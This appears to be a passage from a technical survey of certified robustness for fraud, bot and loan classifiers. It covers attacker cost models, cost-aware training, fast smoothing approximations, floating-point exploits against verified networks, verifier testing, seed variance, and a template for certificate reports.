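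For a numerical feature, the relaxed cost has one price per unit for increases and another for decreases. For a categorical feature, it is the price of the cheapest change times half the L1 distance between the encodings. Changing a card from $(0,1,0,0)$ to $(0,0,1,0)$ therefore costs the full $20, but changing it to $(0,1,1,0)$, a card of two types at once, costs only $10.

The relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so the continuous set contains every example the adversary can afford. A verifier that proved the classifier's decision is constant over this set would therefore give a sound certificate for the money budget. Kireev and colleagues use the set only for training, where gradient descent visits a few of its points. They then test the trained classifiers with their greedy graph search, but don't prove anything about them.

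Some non-linear prices also fit this method. Kireev and colleagues consider loan applicants who improve a credit score by paying to share someone else's good credit history. In their model, each such purchase halves the distance between the score $x$ and the maximum of 1, so reaching $x'$ costs

$$C \log_2 \frac{1 - x}{1 - x'}.$$

Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as moving from 0.9 to 0.95. If the model uses $\log_2(1-x)$ as its input, the cost is a constant times the size of the change in that input. For illustration, $C$ is set to $10,000.

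### What the attacks earned

The tests used about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 online payments from IEEE-CIS and 300,000 home-loan applications. The adversary's gain was the account's number of followers, the payment's amount or the loan's size. Counting the whole loan as gain is accurate only if the borrower never repays.

Without a defence, successful evasions on the payments data earned an average of about $10 to $125 each, depending on the model. The highest average was against TabNet, a neural network for tables, which nearly every test example could evade.

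Averaged over three models, attackers evaded the model on 45% of the payments with a $10 budget and on 57% with a $30 budget. Requiring each attack to recover its cost made little difference, and 56% still succeeded. On Twitter, 87% of the attacks succeeded with unlimited money, but only 22% succeeded at a profit. A defender who treated every evasion as equally serious would overestimate the threat from profit-seeking attackers on Twitter.

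Training against a fixed budget worked on the payments data when the defender chose the right budget. The adversary made a substantial profit only by spending more than the defender had assumed. Training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that the defender would have done better to ignore the three purchasable features. This makes sense because changing all three costs only $20.30, so an adversary with $30 can choose their values freely.

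Ignoring features also gives a provable guarantee. If a classifier doesn't use the device type or email domain, the adversary has to buy a card, so evasion costs at least $20. If it doesn't use the card type either, no budget is enough for an adversary limited to these three features. On the payments, ignoring features lowered average accuracy by 7 points. On the loans, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, barely above guessing, because the adversary could change 28 of the 33 features.

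For the loans, training against a fixed budget gave little protection from gain-seeking adversaries. At a budget of $4,000, it raised the profit from attacking some models. Training with a separate budget for each application worked better. One model trained to prevent only profits of at least a million reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without losing accuracy.

Kireev and colleagues recommend the gain-seeking version when the defender doesn't know the adversary's aim. It protected better against gain-seeking attacks at the same accuracy, and neither version was consistently better against attacks with fixed budgets. The result depends partly on the gain being fixed. When the adversary could spend $1 to raise a payment by $1, training still helped, but stronger training no longer reliably gave more protection.

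### Cost-aware trees

Decision trees need a different training method because they have no useful gradient. In their work on cost-aware trees, Chen and colleagues ask an expert to rate the cost of raising and lowering each feature separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating sets how far the feature may move in that direction, so the box around each training example can extend farther on one side than the other.

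For each split it considers, the training algorithm goes one by one through the examples whose boxes cross the threshold and places each on the side that makes the split worse. It then keeps the split that scores best with the examples placed this way. Going one by one may miss the worst arrangement, but it found a worse one than the earlier four-case method in 88% to 99.7% of the splits.

The training itself does not guarantee robustness. For the evaluation, Chen and colleagues use the exact integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, which finds the smallest change that alters a model's prediction. With a uniform L-infinity cost, the average smallest change for their models was 2.78 times as large as for normally trained boosted trees and 1.25 times as large as for the earlier robust ones.

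A model that has learned little can also have a larger minimal change, because a classifier that rarely changes its answer is hard to evade. On a dataset of engine misfires, the robust random forest quadrupled the minimal change, from 0.028 to 0.111. Its accuracy was 92.3%, but always guessing the more common class would have given 90.5%.

Their security test used about 420,000 examples of links posted on Twitter, described by 25 features of the accounts and of the websites through which the links redirect. The experts rated the cost of adding another website to the redirect chain as negligible and the cost of reducing the geographical distance the chain covers as high. They also rated the cost of lowering an account's number of tweets as negligible, which supports the earlier objection to a graph that forbids deletions.

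The best of 19 models raised the cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of a normally trained model. This cost is measured with weights that come from the sizes of the boxes, not in money. If the expert lets a low-cost feature move twice as far as a medium-cost one, each unit of change in the low-cost feature costs half as much. The figure is exact for the tested inputs, but only under these ratings. To measure the cost in dollars, the defender would have to give each unit of change a real price and run the integer program again.

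### Prices for each category

The relaxation for categorical features in the cost-and-utility paper assigns the lowest price to every change. In their later paper on categorical data, Kireev and colleagues keep a separate price for each category. They price a Yahoo address at $0.12 and an EarthLink address at $50, because an EarthLink address requires an internet contract. Under the older relaxation, the adversary could switch to either address for $0.12.

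The newer relaxation also requires the entries of each one-hot vector to be non-negative and add up to 1. This rules out a card that is fully two types at once, but still allows blends such as half of one card and half of another. Networks trained this way were more accurate with and without an attack in every setting tested.

The method can also make tree models more robust. A neural network first learns an embedding for each category while an attack tries to exploit the differences between categories. The developer then merges categories with similar embeddings and trains ordinary trees on the merged categories. Without merging, a tree could still place a threshold between two almost identical embeddings.

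The table shows accuracy before and after an attack with the given budget.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Ordinary training: before, after | Merged embeddings: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments, $10 | Random forest | 83.6%, 48.0% | 81.0%, 81.0% |
| | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 81.2%, 53.9% | 79.3%, 78.5% |
| Bank-account applications, $1 | Random forest | 72.3%, 42.8% | 65.8%, 65.8% |
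| | LightGBM | 74.1%, 49.2% | 68.1%, 67.5% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | Random forest | 78.0%, 55.2% | 73.4%, 66.7% |
| | LightGBM | 83.1%, 69.9% | 79.6%, 72.5% |

Half of each dataset is fraudulent, and the adversary attacks only that half. The random forest's 35.6-point drop in accuracy on the payments therefore means that it stopped detecting about 71% of all the fraudulent payments when the adversary could spend up to $10 on each.

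The figures after the attack are upper bounds, since the greedy search can miss cheap evasions. But merging could give a proof. If every category the adversary can afford has the same merged embedding as the original, the trees receive identical inputs and the decision can't change. The random forest's unchanged 81.0% and 65.8% suggest that this may have happened for many inputs. A defender could check this by comparing the merged embeddings of the affordable categories, without running an attack.

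For comparison, stumps trained with a method that has an L1 certificate were 52.4% accurate on the payments before the $10 attack and 11.1% after it, while ordinary stumps were 66.9% accurate before and 44.7% after. The L1 certificate limits changes to encoded values but doesn't account for prices, so it didn't protect against the $10 attack.

### FraudBench and the limits of recent tests

FraudBench, the August 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests how much validity rules and limits on the attacker change the measured robustness of fraud models. It mostly reports PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A model that ranks every fraud above every honest payment scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data.

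The table gives results for a small neural network. The third column ignores all rules, while the last two enforce them and freeze the fields the attacker can't control. Sparkov is a set of simulated card payments.

| Dataset (share of positives) | No attack | Attack without rules | Attack with rules and frozen fields | Same attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (3.5%) | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
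| Lending Club (20.0%) | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Sparkov (0.6%) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.577 |

Realistic limits remove most of the damage on the two payment datasets but none on the loan data. The loan model scores 0.105, which means it ranks applicants worse than chance. Borrowers can change fields that this model relies on, such as the amount and term.

The result for IEEE-CIS and the large losses in the previous table come from different adversaries, so they needn't conflict. The limit of 0.1 in FraudBench rules out any switch of category, while the $10 adversary can change the device and email address completely. Zeng and colleagues say that their limit isn't a model of the attacker's costs and that future tests should use money or profit.

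Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on these three datasets. On IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, the adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended one did without one. The training may have improved the network generally, or the ten-step attack may have failed to find the network's weaknesses. Another defence, clipping extreme values before classification, did not help on any of the three datasets.

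The choice of rules also changed which model looked best. On IEEE-CIS, under Square Attack without rules, the neural network scored 0.109 and XGBoost scored 0.037. After the testers discarded invalid records, XGBoost led 0.548 to 0.432. But the neural network's 0.432 is almost exactly its score without an attack, and the same is true on the other two datasets. Discarding invalid records had removed most of the attack's effect, so the second ranking is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

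Test results can also depend heavily on the attack. On a set of real card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. If both attacks obeyed the same limit, the first score greatly overstated the model's robustness. FraudBench contains no certificates that could settle such differences.

### Shared, falling and misjudged prices

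A certificate for one input assumes that the adversary pays the full price of everything used to attack that input, but many purchases can serve several attacks. If a fraudster can use a $20 stolen card for five payments before the bank blocks it, the card costs $4 per payment.

Sharing can also change which evasion is cheapest. Suppose C in the four-change example is a phone that the adversary can reuse, while the other changes need a new purchase for each attack. For a single attack, the cheapest evasion is A, B and D at $40. Over four attacks, C costs $10 per attack, so B and C together cost $25 per attack. The defender therefore has to search again with the new prices rather than dividing the price of the old evasion by four.

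Pricing C at zero gives a minimum of $15, which is a valid lower bound on the cost of each attack however often the adversary reuses the phone. If every purchase is reusable, the bound per attack falls to zero. The adversary must still pay at least $40 for the first evasion, so the certificate limits the profit of the whole campaign but no longer protects each payment separately. To account for bulk discounts, the defender should use the lowest unit price at any volume the adversary might buy.

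Prices can also be wrong. In the first of their two papers, Kireev and colleagues price any change of email domain at $0.20, but in the second they find a Yahoo address for $0.12. A proof based on $0.20 would overstate the cost of switching to a Yahoo address.

An underestimate, as noted earlier, leaves the proof valid. To certify a whole range of prices, the defender can therefore set every price to its lowest plausible value and compute one certificate. Suppose the ranges in the four-change example are these:

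| Change | Lowest price | Original estimate | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15 | $20 | $25 |
| B | $10 | $15 | $20 |
| C | $30 | $40 | $50 |
| D | $2 | $5 | $8 |

At the lowest prices, A, B and D together cost $27, and every other evasion costs more. The detector is therefore safe against any budget below $27, whatever the true prices within these ranges. At the highest prices, the minimum cost is $53, so the true minimum lies between $27 and $53. If the defender knows only that no price is more than 20% below its estimate, the certified cost falls by at most 20%, from $40 to $32.

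Assuming that every price is at its lowest may be too pessimistic if the lowest prices can't all occur together. If at most one of the four prices is below its estimate, the minimum is $35. The defender can find it by lowering one price at a time, with the others at their estimates, and keeping the smallest result.

If the adversary is seeking a gain, the defender also needs to estimate the most the adversary could gain. With a certified cost of $27, a payment is safe if the adversary can earn at most $25 from it, but not if the gain could be anywhere from $20 to $30.

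Defences that rely on training have no such rule for uncertain prices. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the defender must correctly estimate the adversary's costs, budget and gains. A defender can still train on rough estimates and then certify the finished classifier at the lowest plausible prices. Those prices must allow for changes that look impossible now but may become possible. For example, if an email provider that has closed registration might reopen it, the lowest plausible price of its addresses is a few cents, not infinity.

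## Checking whether a certificate holds for the deployed system

A correct proof about a classifier may not apply to the system a company runs. The deployed program may compute a different function, round its numbers, or use newer weights than the certified ones. Anyone who receives a certificate should first find out which function it covers, because the other checks are pointless if the company runs a different one.

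### Which function the proof covers

A certificate for the vote over noisy copies of an input does not cover a single run of the base model, so a company that runs the model only once per input to save time has no guarantee. The noise must also match the noise assumed in the proof, which it does not in Giri and colleagues' malware detector.

Some methods replace the vote with an approximation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) propose Laplace-Bridged Smoothing in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The method runs the network once and treats it as linear around the input. Under this assumption, Gaussian noise on the pixels gives approximately Gaussian class scores. The method then converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, and draws 100,000 samples from it. The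 share of samples in which the predicted class has the highest probability replaces the vote share $p_A$ in the usual radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

Drawing these samples doesn't require running the network again. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, certification with a smaller network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

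Lin and colleagues' lower bound on $p_A$ applies to an approximation of the smoothed classifier, so their results don't establish their claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. They derive the Gaussian scores from a linear model of the network and don't bound the difference between that model and the real network. Their theorem shows that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one implied by the Gaussian scores when those scores vary little. The confidence interval accounts only for the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples.

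This difference can reverse the decision. Take the one-dimensional score $f(t) = 1 - 9t^2$ at $t = 0$, with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$. The score is positive only for $t$ between $-1/3$ and $1/3$, which holds for 49.5% of the noisy copies, so the other class wins the vote. A linear model instead predicts a unanimous vote, because the slope at 0 is zero and noise would never change the score. The derivation for images assumes that the noise is small, but on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise has a length of about 28.

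The experiments also show that the approximation is wrong. Lin and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. With real votes at $\sigma = 0.5$, only 8.4% of the images were correct and certified at radius 0, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With their own method, the figures were 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1. A radius of 1 requires the correct class to receive at least 97.7% of the votes. If both methods used the same test images, the approximation gave the correct class that share on about two thirds of the images where 100,000 real votes could not establish even a majority.

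Those certificates therefore rest on false vote shares, and they don't cover the unsmoothed network either. Anyone who receives certificates from a fast substitute for sampling can check them by sampling real votes on a hundred inputs and comparing the vote shares. At 9.8 seconds per image, this takes about 16 minutes.

### How many certificates may be wrong

At the usual error limit of 0.001 per input, the expected number of wrong certificates among 10,000 sampled ones is at most ten. For the AdaptDel certificates for text, which hold with 95% confidence, it is at most 500. The true numbers are probably lower, because a smoothed classifier is often robust well beyond its certified radius.

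An owner who wants at most a 0.1% chance of any error among 10,000 certificates can divide that 0.1% by 10,000, which allows an error chance of $10^{-7}$ per input. In the earlier example of 100,000 unanimous votes, this lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.80. But the owner must also count failed attempts. A program that repeats each failed certification with fresh noise until it succeeds risks a new error each time, and after a thousand attempts on the same input, a false certificate may be more likely than not.

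### Certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed for smoothing by giving up the guarantee for each input. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the model's score for the predicted class is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive. They take the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an input that the full certificate rejected.

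The guarantee limits how often the adversary changes a prediction and the proxy still approves it. In the experiments the limit $\alpha$ is 5% of all inputs. Since the adversary can make approval more likely by altering the input, the error rate on clean inputs has to be lower than $\alpha$. For Gaussian noise and changes of length $r$, the target is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

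At $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. As a precaution, the calibration adds one error to the observed count. Even if the proxy makes no errors on 500 inputs, its estimated rate is $1/501$, or 0.2%, which is too high for a radius of 0.75. This probably explains why the standard proxy has no result at that radius. Lowering the estimate to 0.08% would take at least 1,200 calibration inputs.

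The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of all images that passed the proxy but not the full certificate.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | Approved without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |

The proxy needs 51 runs of the network per image, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing, and 50 of the 51 are used to find the predicted class. A second version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At radius 0.14, this version needs 829 runs on average and certifies 72.35% of the images, 2.29 points more than full smoothing alone. The additional images are the unsupported approvals, which are never rechecked with the full certificate.

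The 5% limit applies to all inputs, not only to the approved ones. In a test on news texts where the adversary could insert five tokens, the proxy approved 4.5% of the texts, and the reported risk was 3.3%. If the risk has the same meaning as in the image results, nearly three quarters of the approvals had no support from the full certificate. (They aren't necessarily wrong, because the full certificate also rejects some robust inputs.)

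The average can also hide a complete failure on a rare class. In the IEEE-CIS data, 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, so a proxy that approved a successful evasion for every one of them would still be within the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for each class, and assume the adversary can't control which clean inputs arrive. A fraudster breaks this assumption by opening a hundred accounts and keeping those that the proxy misjudges. The proxy is better suited to the uses they suggest, such as auditing large datasets or monitoring robustness, than to a detector that faces such an adversary.

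### Rounding

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. Adding 0.02 to one million therefore gives one million, and subtracting one million again gives 0 instead of 0.02. If the margin between two classes' scores is tiny, such errors can change the predicted class.

Jia and Rinard turned this into an attack on verified networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that Jia and Rinard found an efficient way to search for counterexamples to false robustness claims and a way to construct networks that exploit the weaknesses of incomplete verifiers.

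Lipschitz certificates overestimate how fast the scores can change, which leaves some room for error, but they can still be false when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code has been formally proven correct. Murray searched for false certificates by using an ordinary attack to move a test image across the decision boundary, then repeatedly halving the distance along the line back to the original image. This search found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the networks' usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a second search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

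The result changes if the adversary can alter the weights. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz constant the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers make the rounding errors about a million times larger.

The altered network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but 24 of these certificates were false, because the search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples. A company that receives a network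 and its certificates from an outside supplier cannot rely on a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. The computed function therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so increasing the constant does not solve the problem. Murray instead keeps the constant $L$ of the exact network and separately bounds the rounding error for every input within the radius. The margin must exceed $L\varepsilon$ by enough to cover this error. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had disproved and took only milliseconds per input. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding error with a 64-bit version of the network recovered most of the loss.

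Whether a certificate holds also depends on the number format of the deployed system. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. If a developer rounds the weights to fewer bits after certification to make the program faster, the new network needs its own certificate.

### Errors in the verifier

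A verifier is a large program, and its errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most networks. Le and Cao cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues (2025) that targets rounding errors, where 3% of the verdicts were wrong. They also report that the same verification could give different results on different hardware at VNN-COMP 2025.

At the competition, a tool that claims a counterexample has to supply one that works. Earlier rules let the counterexample violate the input limits slightly, so a point just outside the allowed box could count against a correct proof for the box, and the organisers might have to accept two contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the input had to obey the limits exactly. The organisers then ran the network on this input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the output missed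 the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't treat the result as evidence that another tool's proof was wrong.

A false proof can still go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, address this by building networks whose robustness follows from their construction. Suppose a pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The expression

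$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.4 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6)$$

is zero throughout that range. A network that begins by applying such an expression to every pixel passes the same numbers to its later layers for every allowed image. Its decision can't change, however large and complicated those layers are.

Another construction uses pairs of units such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. The first is never smaller than the second, but when $s$ lies between −1 and 1, a verifier that bounds the units separately can only prove that the difference is at least −1. Adding more pairs makes the proof harder without changing the answer.

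Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on networks of this kind. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error in popular tools. However, all these test cases are robust, so a broken verifier that certified everything would pass every test. A buyer of certificates also needs cases that are not robust. One of the constructions can provide them, because it computes the exact distance to the nearest input of another class. The published cases use a radius just below this distance, but a tester can create a non-robust case by choosing a radius just above it.

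Running the network on sampled inputs is another useful check. ACT, a tool that took part in the 2026 competition, compares the values inside the network with the bounds its verifier computed. A single value outside its bounds proves that something is wrong with the verifier.

The verifier also has to read the specification correctly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old file format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different versions. The format released in 2026 has a formal grammar.

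### Repeating the result

A certificate applies to only one set of weights. Retraining a model on the same data produces different weights, and Le and Cao measured the effect. They trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. All ten reached at least 99.4% accuracy. Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

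At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the networks had certificates for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference. For recognising frost in NASA images of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

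Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. They rightly object that none of the papers reports a confidence interval, but their experiment is weak evidence against those results. They used ordinary training and chose radii where the certified share falls from high to low, which is where differences between networks show most. Certified training on MNIST usually aims at radii of 0.1 or 0.3. It also produces networks that are easier to verify, so the variation between seeds may be smaller.

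They also object to training several networks and keeping the one with the most certificates. The individual certificates remain valid, because each is a proof about the chosen network. But the network's certified share on the images used to select it will tend to be too high. On MNIST, the networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311, probably in part because a share measured on only 50 images can easily be off by 7 points. A developer who selects a network this way should measure its certified share on new inputs.

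Companies routinely retrain fraud and bot detectors. A company that updates its detector every month needs new certificates every month, even if accuracy hardly changes.

### Feature extraction and missing changes

With discrete data, a correct proof can be irrelevant to the deployed system because it covers only what happens after the system has computed the features. To check the feature-extraction step, a tester can change real accounts, payments or programs, run the deployed extraction code on them, and see whether the resulting vectors lie in the perturbation set. A single vector outside the set shows that the set is too small, but finding none doesn't prove that it is large enough.

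Some encoders turn a category that was absent from the training data into a vector of zeros, which a certificate limited to valid one-hot vectors doesn't cover. An adversary who can leave a field empty or enter an unknown value may therefore submit an input outside the proof without breaking any of the real system's rules.

The direction of the changes also matters, because a deployed classifier receives the input after the adversary has altered it. If the adversary can insert words, a certificate for a received text has to cover deletions, as with fake links in a graph. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set of possible originals the inverse ball. When changes have prices, a certificate for a received payment likewise has to cover every original that the adversary could have turned into it within the budget, using the prices in the direction of the attack.

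The other mistake is to leave out a change that the adversary can make. A verifier cannot detect this omission because it examines only the set the defender supplies. If investigators know what an account looked like before and after a confirmed evasion, they can check whether the specification allows that change and whether its price is low enough. They should repeat the check when the platform adds a function or a new service starts selling something previously unavailable, since either can give the adversary a new option.

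### What to include in a report

An outsider needs more than a certified accuracy and a radius to make these checks. The table lists what a usable report contains, with example entries for an imaginary fraud detector that uses randomized smoothing.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Certified function | A vote over 100,000 copies of a payment record, each showing 20 of its 100 fields; the live system uses the same vote |
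| Exact version | Checksums of the weights and the feature-extraction code |
| Allowed changes | Any two fields, to any value, including an empty one |
| Known gaps | Opening a new account; purchases that change three or more fields |
| Type of guarantee | Holds for each payment separately, with an error of at most 0.001; at most 4 wrong certificates expected among 4,000 |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit; the proof does not cover rounding |
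| Verification software | Name, version, hardware, and results on test cases with known answers |
| Results | Of 4,000 fraudulent payments, the detector flags 91%, still flags 80% under the strongest attack tried, and has certificates for 64% |
| Repetition | Certified share between 58% and 66% over five training seeds; developers chose the deployed network on separate data |
| Reasons to certify again | Retraining, a new field, a different number format, or a newly discovered way to alter a payment |
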